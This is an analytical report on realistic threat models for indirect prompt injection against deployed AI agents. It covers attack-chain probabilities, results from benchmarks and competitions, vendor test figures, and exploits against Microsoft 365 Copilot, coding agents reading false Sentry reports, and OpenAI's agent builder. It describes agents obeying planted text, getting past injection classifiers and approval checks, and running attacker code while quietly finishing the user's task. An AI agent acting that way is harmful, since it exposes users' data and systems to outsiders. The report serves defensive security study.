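# Realistic threat models for prompt injection against deployed AI agents

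## How an AI agent can be attacked through what it reads

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as email, a web browser or a command line. People use agents to sort inboxes, repair software, compare products and fill in forms. Nearly all of that work involves reading things other people wrote, and anyone who can write something an agent will read can try to give it instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Researchers have made it work against many products. It is less clear how useful it is to a criminal or an intelligence service, because a demonstration can succeed under conditions no real attacker would have.

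"Agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent also keeps track of what has happened over many turns, makes plans and changes its surroundings. The ability to change its surroundings raises the stakes, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can take a harmful action, such as sending a file, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

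*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic mechanism of an agent as a model calling tools in a loop. The user types a task, and the model writes a request for a tool, for example to open the newest message in an inbox. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then processes all of the text so far and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

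### One stream of text

After a few turns, an agent's input contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, the model's own working notes and whatever the tools returned. The model receives all of it as a single stream of tokens (word fragments). Developers divide the stream with tags that mark the role of each passage, such as user or tool output (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). Training is supposed to make the model rank these roles, so that it can use information from a web page but never follows instructions in it. But the tags don't enforce the boundaries between roles. According to *ASIDE* (2025), a proposal for a different model design, current architectures have no built-in mechanism for separating instructions from data.

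Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's words to the database in a slot that it can never treat as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security staff not to expect the same fix for prompt injection. He argues that a language model has no such slot, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant whom an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

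Ye and colleagues looked for the weakness in models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of text in different role tags and trained a classifier to identify the role from that activity. Because only the tags varied, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. It scored the passages of model reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning with the tags in place and 83% after the researchers removed every tag, so style alone produced nearly the same internal signal as the tags. That signal also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the least role confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

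Models do not obey every instruction they read. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But training makes refusal likely, not certain, and the failure rate depends on the input. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a checkpoint that correctly rejects 99% of unauthorised requests, which still lets an attacker search for the other 1%.

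Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in outside material, because agents need some of them. A tool's documentation has to change what the agent does, or the agent could not use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe a user who asks for a summary of one bug report. That report depends on a second one, so the agent sensibly decides to summarise both. Outside text has altered the task, as it does in an injection. The useful change differs from the harmful one in its scope and in the provenance of the text behind it (the record of where the text came from and who has changed it). Agents today have poor means of establishing provenance.

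### Direct and indirect injection

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). At that time it meant direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing to the model, for instance to make a chatbot drop its rules.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, which makes the user the victim. They saw that once a model retrieves material from elsewhere, an attacker can leave text where the model will find it and no longer needs access to the conversation. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they built themselves. The text could reach the model through public web pages, emails, code repositories or even something a victim copies and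 pastes. They noted that the attack takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. They also foresaw that injected text could copy itself into a model's memory and survive the session.

In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system directly. From here on, "prompt injection" means this indirect kind unless otherwise noted.

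### The steps an attack must complete

An indirect attack can fail at any of five steps: the attacker has to place the text, the agent has to read it, the model has to follow it, a tool has to carry out the action, and the attacker has to gain something from the result.

Placing malicious text is usually easy, though spam filters and moderators remove some of it. Getting an agent to read it can be much harder. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that, across 11 standard document collections, malicious text without special tailoring never came up in response to natural queries. A planted page has no effect if no search returns it, and Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) base the defence in *SearchInject* on this fact. Attackers don't face this obstacle when an assistant opens every incoming email, because they can send the text directly to it.

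An agent can follow an injected instruction and still fail to achieve the attacker's goal. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight web agents on nine replica websites and recorded separately whether the agent clicked the planted button or link and whether the website's final state showed that the attacker's goal had been achieved. By the second, stricter measure, attacks that the researchers' software refined from earlier results succeeded in about 20% of runs on average, a figure that also covers instructions added to the user's own request. An agent that stops short may simply lack the skill to finish. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent seems to resist an injection only because following it is too much work, and describes tests that vary how many pages the agent must visit to comply. If this happens, part of today's apparent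 safety could disappear as agents get better at long tasks.

To make an agent take a harmful action, an attacker needs what OpenAI, borrowing terms from software security, calls a "source" and a "sink". The source is some way to influence the system, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same injection may do little harm if the agent runs in a tight sandbox, which limits the files, networks and programs it can reach, but a lot if the agent has stored passwords and access to the whole disk. Even a completed action may gain the attacker nothing, for example if the stolen file is worthless or the bank reverses the payment.

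The chance of a completed attack is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(gain) = P(placed) × P(read, if placed) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(carried out, if obeyed) × P(gain, if carried out)

In an example with invented figures, an attacker posts a comment that has a 0.9 chance of surviving moderation. The chance that the target's agent then reads it is 0.2, that the model obeys it is 0.5, that the tools complete the action is 0.4, and that the result is worth something to the attacker is 0.5. The attack's overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.018, or 1.8%. A laboratory that gave the same text directly to the same model and counted how often it obeyed would report 50%, nearly 28 times as much.

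The conditions in the formula matter because multiplying averages taken over all agents will understate the danger if the agents that obey most readily also have the loosest permissions. A 1.8% chance of success should not reassure the defender if attempts take little effort, since a thousand of them would still yield 18 successful attacks on average. The actual count could be far from 18 because copies of one model tend to react alike. If the agent reads everything that arrives, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the product rises to 9%.

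Published tests cover different parts of this chain. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the state of the test environment shows that the agent took the attacker's action, so its success rates cover both obeying the injected instruction and carrying it out with a tool. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers prepared each conversation in advance and gave contestants a marked slot for their text, so contestants did not have to find a way to get the agent to read it. The organisers present their results as an upper bound on vulnerability and make no claim about how often real attacks happen.

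### What makes an attack realistic

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know, what they want and what resources they have. An attack is realistic only if the attacker can reach the content the agent reads, knows enough about the agent, profits from success, can repeat the attempt, and has no easier way to achieve the same goal.

Reach is the easiest of these to check, and some testers now require it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan on 85 recorded agent sessions, in which testers could insert text only in places that arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach. Without such a rule, testers can end up assuming that the attacker can write to a victim's private files, which would mean the attacker had already broken in.

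Attackers vary more in what they know. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* distinguishes an attacker who knows the user's exact task, including file names and recipients' addresses, from one who has no idea what the user will ask. It separately distinguishes full access to the model's internals from the ability to send it queries and read the replies. Most outsiders know neither the user's task nor the model's internals. The organisers of the competition concede that real attackers would need separate reconnaissance to learn such things as target email addresses or the names of available tools. A state agency interested in one ministry can do that work, while a criminal who targets thousands of strangers mostly can't. Users sometimes make up for an attacker's ignorance by giving the agent broad instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against giving an agent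 wide discretion over an inbox, because broad instructions make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model.

Attackers are often after information. OpenAI says the attacks it sees on ChatGPT mostly try to send a secret from the conversation to a third party. An attacker may also want to sell something. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a product's provider control only the content attached to that product. In one of their three test environments, the injected content raised the share of cases in which users approved the product by 77.4 percentage points on average. Other models played the users, so the figure is weak evidence about real shoppers, but sellers have an obvious motive to try such attacks.

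A single poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it, as Brodt and colleagues point out. But David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may give them away. Criminals who rely on many attacks have to accept that exposure, while an intelligence service may need only one success.

Attackers can also use easier methods than prompt injection. Agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that attackers can steal these credentials when organisations share them between agents or protect them badly. An attacker with stolen credentials can act as the agent without having to manipulate the model. Attackers can also phish the human user. Success rates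 measured on an agent can't establish whether prompt injection is the attacker's easiest option, because that also depends on how difficult the alternatives are.

### Five test cases

The following five cases differ in where the attacker's text is and which step is hardest. These are the cases to judge each defence against.

- *A stranger's web page* carries the text, and an agent comes across it while searching or browsing for its user. Publishing costs almost nothing, but the attacker rarely knows which agents will visit or what they will be doing.

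- *A stranger's email* goes straight to an inbox that an agent manages; in the Frontier Model Forum's example, hidden instructions direct the agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. The attacker chooses the victim, and no search engine stands in the way.

- *An outsider's comment in a trusted service* sits among legitimate material, for example in a discussion on a site where programmers share code. The user trusts the site and has logged the agent in, yet almost anyone may be able to post there.

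- *A compromised supplier* provides a tool, component or data feed that the agent already relies on. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to a purchasing agent and can then alter contracts and approve payments with that agent's privileges.

- *An instruction stored in the agent's memory or settings* begins as text from one of the other routes, which the agent then saves. It can give the attacker persistent control, meaning influence that outlasts the session in which the agent first read the text.

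## What laboratory tests and competitions measure

Most tests of prompt injection cover only the middle steps of an attack, obeying the attacker's instructions and carrying them out, because the tester makes sure that the agent reads them. Published attack success rates range from 0% to 92%, depending on the model and the rules of the test, including how many attempts the attacker gets.

### The Gray Swan competition

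*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan and sponsored by AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

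The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as shopping, medical or smart-home software; in 15, it worked on code; and in 8, it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario opened partway through a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The contestant added text to something the agent was about to read, such as a product review or a code comment. The agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls, and the contestant saw what it did.

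In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. Software checked whether the agent had taken the target action, for example by calling a particular tool with particular arguments. Then a language model read the agent's reply to the user and judged whether that reply hid the attack. The organisers added the second check because users tend to read only the final reply rather than a long log of tool calls.

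The secrecy rule lowers the published rates. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts stayed hidden. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter stayed hidden, which implies that its agents took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a thief who needs a file sent once and may not care if the user finds out a minute later.

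Contestants had several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation before writing, and they knew the exact action to cause, down to the arguments of the tool call. They could also watch the agent respond and revise their text as often as they liked before submitting it for scoring. The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen model inputs, and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. The organisers describe the set-up as "more permissive than typical real-world conditions" and treat the rates as an upper bound on what an attack can achieve in one turn.

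The bound holds for access but not for skill, because the rate counts every attempt, including first drafts and those by beginners. When the organisers reran successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked on the same model again at least half the time. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore averages thousands of failed drafts with a few dozen texts that work often, and an attacker who already has one of those texts is much more likely to succeed. Some texts were also easy to reuse. Contestants got one template to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models, with only small changes.

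Successful attacks carried over to weaker models far better than to stronger ones. The 44 attacks in the organisers' sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that practising on a weak downloaded model, which criminals can do in private and without limit, prepares them poorly for attacking a strong one.

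Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which the organisers built from real software projects and records of real coding sessions. The success rate there was 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 4.8% for agents using other tools. The organisers suggest that the coding scenarios looked more like the material developers use for safety training. If they are right, artificial scenarios may overstate how easily an injection succeeds against an agent in ordinary work.

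### Harm within the task

In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains the attacker's text. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, and the user misses the deadline and loses money.

This is in-task harm, a harmful action that uses only the tools and permissions the agent needs for its legitimate task. An inbox assistant would be useless if it couldn't mark messages as read and decide which ones to mention, so its log would look normal after the attack. The scenario is less plausible as a real crime. Few strangers profit from someone else's missed deadline, and the attacker would have to know that the message existed and how the mailbox identified it, both of which the contestants could see.

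In-task harm makes more sense for an attacker who is a party to the business the agent is handling. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built a benchmark at Amazon around such attackers. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives false grounds for $1,074.99. The agent would issue a refund anyway, so the attack only has to raise the amount, and the buyer gains $175 if it succeeds.

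The attacker in this benchmark has much less access than the Gray Swan contestants had. He is a vendor, buyer, seller or code contributor who can write only where someone in that role normally writes. He plants the text in advance, never sees the agent's reasoning and doesn't know the user's exact request. The benchmark has 90 such cases from office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. Each case has several texts aimed at the same harmful outcome. Some contain direct instructions to the agent, while others contain only a false rule, a false limit on what the system allows or a false fact.

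With no defence, these attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average across five models, from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. Direct orders succeeded 15.0% of the time and false rules 21.2%. The gap widened when Zhang and colleagues added software that detects and removes injected text. The success rate of direct orders fell to 2.4%, but false claims about what a figure meant succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false claims about the current facts 12.1%. A defence that restricted which tool calls the agent could make only reduced the success rate to 15.4%, because the attacks used tools that the task required.

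Whether a lie in a refund claim is prompt injection depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues count any text meant to settle a question that its source has no right to settle. A buyer, for example, may say why he wants a refund but may not set the amount. This is broader than the usual definition, which requires the model to follow an attacker's instructions, so the 17.0% is not directly comparable with rates from other tests. The broader definition does match an attacker's view, since he gets his $175 whether the agent follows his instructions or believes his lie.

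The design helps the attacker by guaranteeing that the agent will face the decision the attacker wants to influence, which a real buyer could not arrange. But each request also identifies the record that should settle the question, so an attentive agent can catch the lie. A user who only asks the agent to sort out a dispute gives it less information.

### Longer tasks at a real command line

The Gray Swan agents acted for a single turn. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole jobs, such as fixing a program or deploying a web service, which they carried out by typing commands into an isolated computer. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios, ranging from stealing passwords to corrupting the sources from which programmers download software. The attacker's text was fixed and appeared in places such as file contents, file names, settings files or program output.

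Over 26,220 undefended runs on 19 models, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the record of each run, and 15.4% when software checked for traces such as a stolen file or an altered password. The gap between the two measures can be wider for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate by the first measure, 3.2%, but 11.4% by the second. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the 3.2% as robustness, because a spending cap cut that model's runs short. A small Gemini model had the highest rate, 41.9%.

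No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. GPT-5 agents, for example, fell for 26.3% of the attacks but still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. They often carried out the attacker's instructions as if they were another step in the task, so a user who checked only that the task was done would notice nothing wrong.

These agents ran in a simple research harness whose only tool was a command line. To see whether the results held for real products, Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks, with the same model and task, in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Chance may explain some of the drop, since successful attacks in the Gray Swan reruns often failed when repeated even under identical conditions. Still, the drop is too large for the 19.6% to serve as an estimate for commercial coding agents.

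The attacks also differ in who could carry them out. Anyone can publish a software project with hostile text in its description, but an attacker would normally need a compromised supplier or an earlier break-in to change a company's own settings file. An average over all the hiding places combines both kinds of attack.

### What developers report about their own models

The competition's models date from 2025, and developers have since published results for newer ones. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the American company Reflection, is among the most informative because it gives results from two very different tests of the same model.

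In the first test, Reflection planted one fixed message in the results of the agent's tool calls. Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of 949 attempts in one set of environments and 3.6% of 560 in another. The rates fell to 0.3% and 0% when the company added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to treat tool results as data and never as a source of new orders. Results for other models without the policy varied widely. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried out the attacker's goal, while Inkling 1T did so in 43.4% and 45.4% of attempts. Reflection cautions that the test measures resistance to one impersonation attack, not to attackers who adapt.

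The second test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per session. Gray Swan reports two measures for this kind of test. One is the attack success rate, the share of all attempts that work, and the other is the break rate, the share of scenarios in which any attempt works. Against Beam, individual injection attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. A model that looks nearly safe against a fixed message can therefore be breakable by a patient opponent. (Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so it may be less effective against others.)

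In INFUSE, explicit instructions to ignore injected commands also cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where attacks had done especially well. Nobody had rewritten those attacks to get around the instructions, so the improvement may not hold against adaptive attacks.

Anthropic publishes the most detail. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other area of agent safety over the previous model. The technology news site The Decoder reports in *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* that, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Japanese news aggregator TechFeed gives single-attempt rates of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, on a benchmark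 of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust so far on the same benchmark. The card's injection tests reflect the product that customers use, in which a filter can hand a suspicious request to an older model, whereas the Gray Swan competition tested models with such protection off.

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios where it acted as a browser agent. That is a strong result, but a sample this small can't rule out a modest failure rate. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still include none of those about one time in twenty.

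Direct and indirect attacks need separate tests because a model can resist one much better than the other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes results that OpenAI reported in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed straight into the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content, about 75 times the direct rate. Its two sister models failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the hidden attacks.

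OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 2.0% aren't directly comparable because the companies didn't use the same attacks or the same number of tries. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared what the large developers published for their models in spring 2026. Anthropic tested four kinds of agent and, for several of them, showed how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI tested one kind, with known attacks, and gave a single score. Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on a public set of 97 tasks.

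Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant and all of them failed. He takes this as a sign that the way developers train models now makes injection much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures don't rule out success by someone with a better method.

### What repetition does to a small rate

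A low success rate protects a user only if the attacker gets few tries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, an attacker with the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100). At the highest rate, 8.5%, the chance is about 59% in ten attempts.

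Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks had a success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% in a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The article also reports rates as high as 92% for rival models. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts, which is close, but 99% within 100, which is far too high. It also slightly overestimates the rates for the newer models. From TechFeed's single-attempt rates, it predicts 3.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Opus 4.8, while the measured rates are 2.0% and 5.5%.

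The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If half of all scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt in the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average success rate for a single attempt would again be 4.7%. After ten attempts in each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 31% of scenarios, and after 100 in about 50%, which is the maximum. The competition results were similarly uneven. In the main rounds, contestants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, but on Opus 4.5 in only 13.

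The independence assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour, because contestants learn from earlier attempts. They can improve a draft after seeing why it failed, and reuse one that works. The formula does not account for this because it holds p constant.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker may get only a few tries at each victim. A hundred strange emails to the same manager would probably trigger a spam filter or make the manager suspicious. The attacker also gets little feedback. If nothing happens after he sends a message, he can't tell whether the model refused, the filter removed the message or the agent never opened it. He can test attacks on his own account with the same product, but that account won't have the victim's inbox, settings or instructions.

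A criminal can get around the limit by attacking many victims once each. Anthropic gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes. A spy who wants a particular official's files can't use this approach, because success against anyone else wouldn't help.

### Which assumptions favour which side

| Assumption | Tests that make it | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task leads it to the attacker's text | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*; Zhang and colleagues; Shade test in *Beam Model Technical Report* | Attacker |
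| The attacker sees the conversation and knows the exact action to cause | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Attacker |
| Many attempts, at no risk of exposure | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*; Shade test in *Beam Model Technical Report* | Attacker |
| Vendors' filters are off | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Attacker |
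| A simple research harness replaces the commercial product | Nguyen and colleagues | Attacker |
| The attack text is fixed in advance | Nguyen and colleagues; main test of Zhang and colleagues; first test in *Beam Model Technical Report* | Defender |
| The attack must succeed within one turn | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*; Shade test in *Beam Model Technical Report* | Defender |
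| The attack must stay hidden from the user | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Defender |
| The user's request names the record to trust | Zhang and colleagues | Defender |
| Effort stops at a set time or number of attempts | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*; Shade test in *Beam Model Technical Report* | Defender |

How much each assumption matters depends on the attack. Tests that guarantee the agent reads the injected text exaggerate the danger from a stranger's web page far more than from a stranger's email. Assuming that the attacker knows the target action matters a great deal in the missed-deadline scenario, where the attacker has to single out one message, and much less in the refund case, where the buyer already knows what he is claiming.

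The one-turn limit mostly helps the defender, since it rules out attacks that build up over several exchanges. It may sometimes help the attacker, because a longer session would give the agent or its user more chances to notice something wrong.

The contestants' limited effort makes the results least useful for judging the best-funded attackers. Hundreds of people shared a prize pool of $40,000, while an intelligence service could spend far more on attacking a single ministry. Contestants also showed no sign of running out of ideas. For every model, including the most resistant, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition closed.

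## Demonstrations against products in use

Four demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 succeeded against commercial products in the form that customers use, which most laboratory tests don't have to do. The attacker needed very different things in each. One attack required only the victim's email address, while another required a malicious program already running in the victim's browser.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

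Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal internal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and held back the details until June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

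An attacker could target Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, without an account at the victim's company and without the victim clicking anything. Copilot searches for material relevant to a user's question and adds it to the model's context (its input text), so a stranger's email could be included alongside confidential documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract anything in that context and did not rely on any specific user behaviour. The victim did have to be using Copilot, because it retrieves material only in response to a request.

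*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email also got past two of Microsoft's defences. The attack first evaded the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injected instructions, and then a measure that removes links from Copilot's answers. Skilled researchers beat both defences, but we can't infer from this how many ordinary attempts the same defences stop.

Copilot was vulnerable in its default configuration, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* points out, so Microsoft could not object, as vendors often do, that the demonstration depended on unusual settings. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone had used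 it maliciously.

Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack researchers had already seen in a dozen products. Each of those products could read private data, take in text from strangers and send data out. Three months later, OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could have let attackers extract messages from users' linked Gmail accounts. The security firm Radware had found the flaw, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025).

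### A false error report for coding agents

The Sentry service collects error reports from running software so that developers can fix the faults. A website sends its reports using a key that is visible in the site's code, so anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes planting instructions in such reports, an attack the researchers named "agentjacking". When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the false report from Sentry and ran the researchers' code on the developer's machine.

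The developer had done nothing unusual. The agent could run commands with all of the developer's privileges, so the attacker could reach cloud keys, access tokens and the addresses of private code repositories. Of the five test cases, this one is closest to an outsider's comment in a trusted service, although few developers would expect strangers to be able to write to their error log.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The rate in the Gray Swan coding scenarios was 2.5%. Part of the difference is that Tenet measured a finished attack, while the Gray Swan competition's average included thousands of failed drafts. The developer's request probably also helped Tenet's attack, because someone who asks an agent to fix reported errors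 wants it to act on the reports, so running a suggested repair looks like part of the task.

That may also explain why the agents ran the code even when Tenet told them to ignore untrusted data. Similar warnings had sharply reduced the success of fixed attacks in tests by Reflection and by Nguyen and colleagues. But Muncaster doesn't say how many attempts the 85% is based on, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is.

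Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report. Sentry intends those keys to be public, so this is a count of places where an outsider can write, and it includes organisations whose developers never connect an agent to Sentry. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that agents at more than 100 companies, one of them among the hundred largest in the United States, ran Tenet's test code. This is better evidence of danger, because those agents belonged to real organisations and had whatever settings their owners had chosen. The two figures can't be combined into a success rate, because Tenet does not say that it tried every organisation on the list.

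Tenet sells security for AI agents and has released a standalone tool against this attack, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. In August it announced a related technique, in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around the firewall. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* leads with Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This is also an estimate of exposure, not a count of companies harmed.

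Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June and published six days later. Sentry acknowledged the problem but would not fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. It added a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's attack. Sentry has a point, since a service that accepts error reports from the public can't tell which errors really happened. It could label the contents as outside text before passing them to an agent, but Ye and colleagues found that models respond to the style of a passage almost regardless of its label. Tenet agrees that the weakness lies in the models, and argues that the attack can now be stopped only in the agent itself, at the moment it acts.

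Unlike EchoLeak, agentjacking became public before anyone had closed the underlying attack path. Tenet reports tests of the attack and no thefts, but criminal use would be hard to notice because the developer has authorised every step.

### A link that built an agent

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees create their own agents by describing them in a chat. These agents can work across Outlook, Gmail, Slack and other services, and can run on a schedule. In June 2026, Zenity Labs found that a link to the agent builder could contain instructions, which the builder followed as soon as the page loaded. The researchers called the flaw AgentForger.

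The attacker had to get the link to an employee, for example by email, and the employee had to click it. The employee also had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service to ChatGPT. After the click, the builder made a new agent with access to those connected services and set it to run every five minutes. The agent took further instructions from the attacker by email and sent the results back.

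By default, an agent built this way asks its user before it sends mail or takes other sensitive actions. In Zenity's demonstration, the link also included an instruction to turn off this check for Outlook, and the builder followed it. Such a check offers little protection against an attacker who can write in the chat, because chat messages can turn it off.

Zenity then tried about a dozen uses for such an agent. According to its *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the agent could map the organisation, collect files and passwords, impersonate the employee and send colleagues phishing messages that created more agents of the same kind. The agent kept running after the victim closed the page, so the attacker kept control.

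AgentForger's link submitted the attacker's text to the agent as though the user had typed it, whereas in most indirect injections the agent comes across the text while reading something else. Web developers have long known a similar flaw, cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw within four days by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked to create malicious AI workers* reports no evidence that criminals had found or used the flaw.

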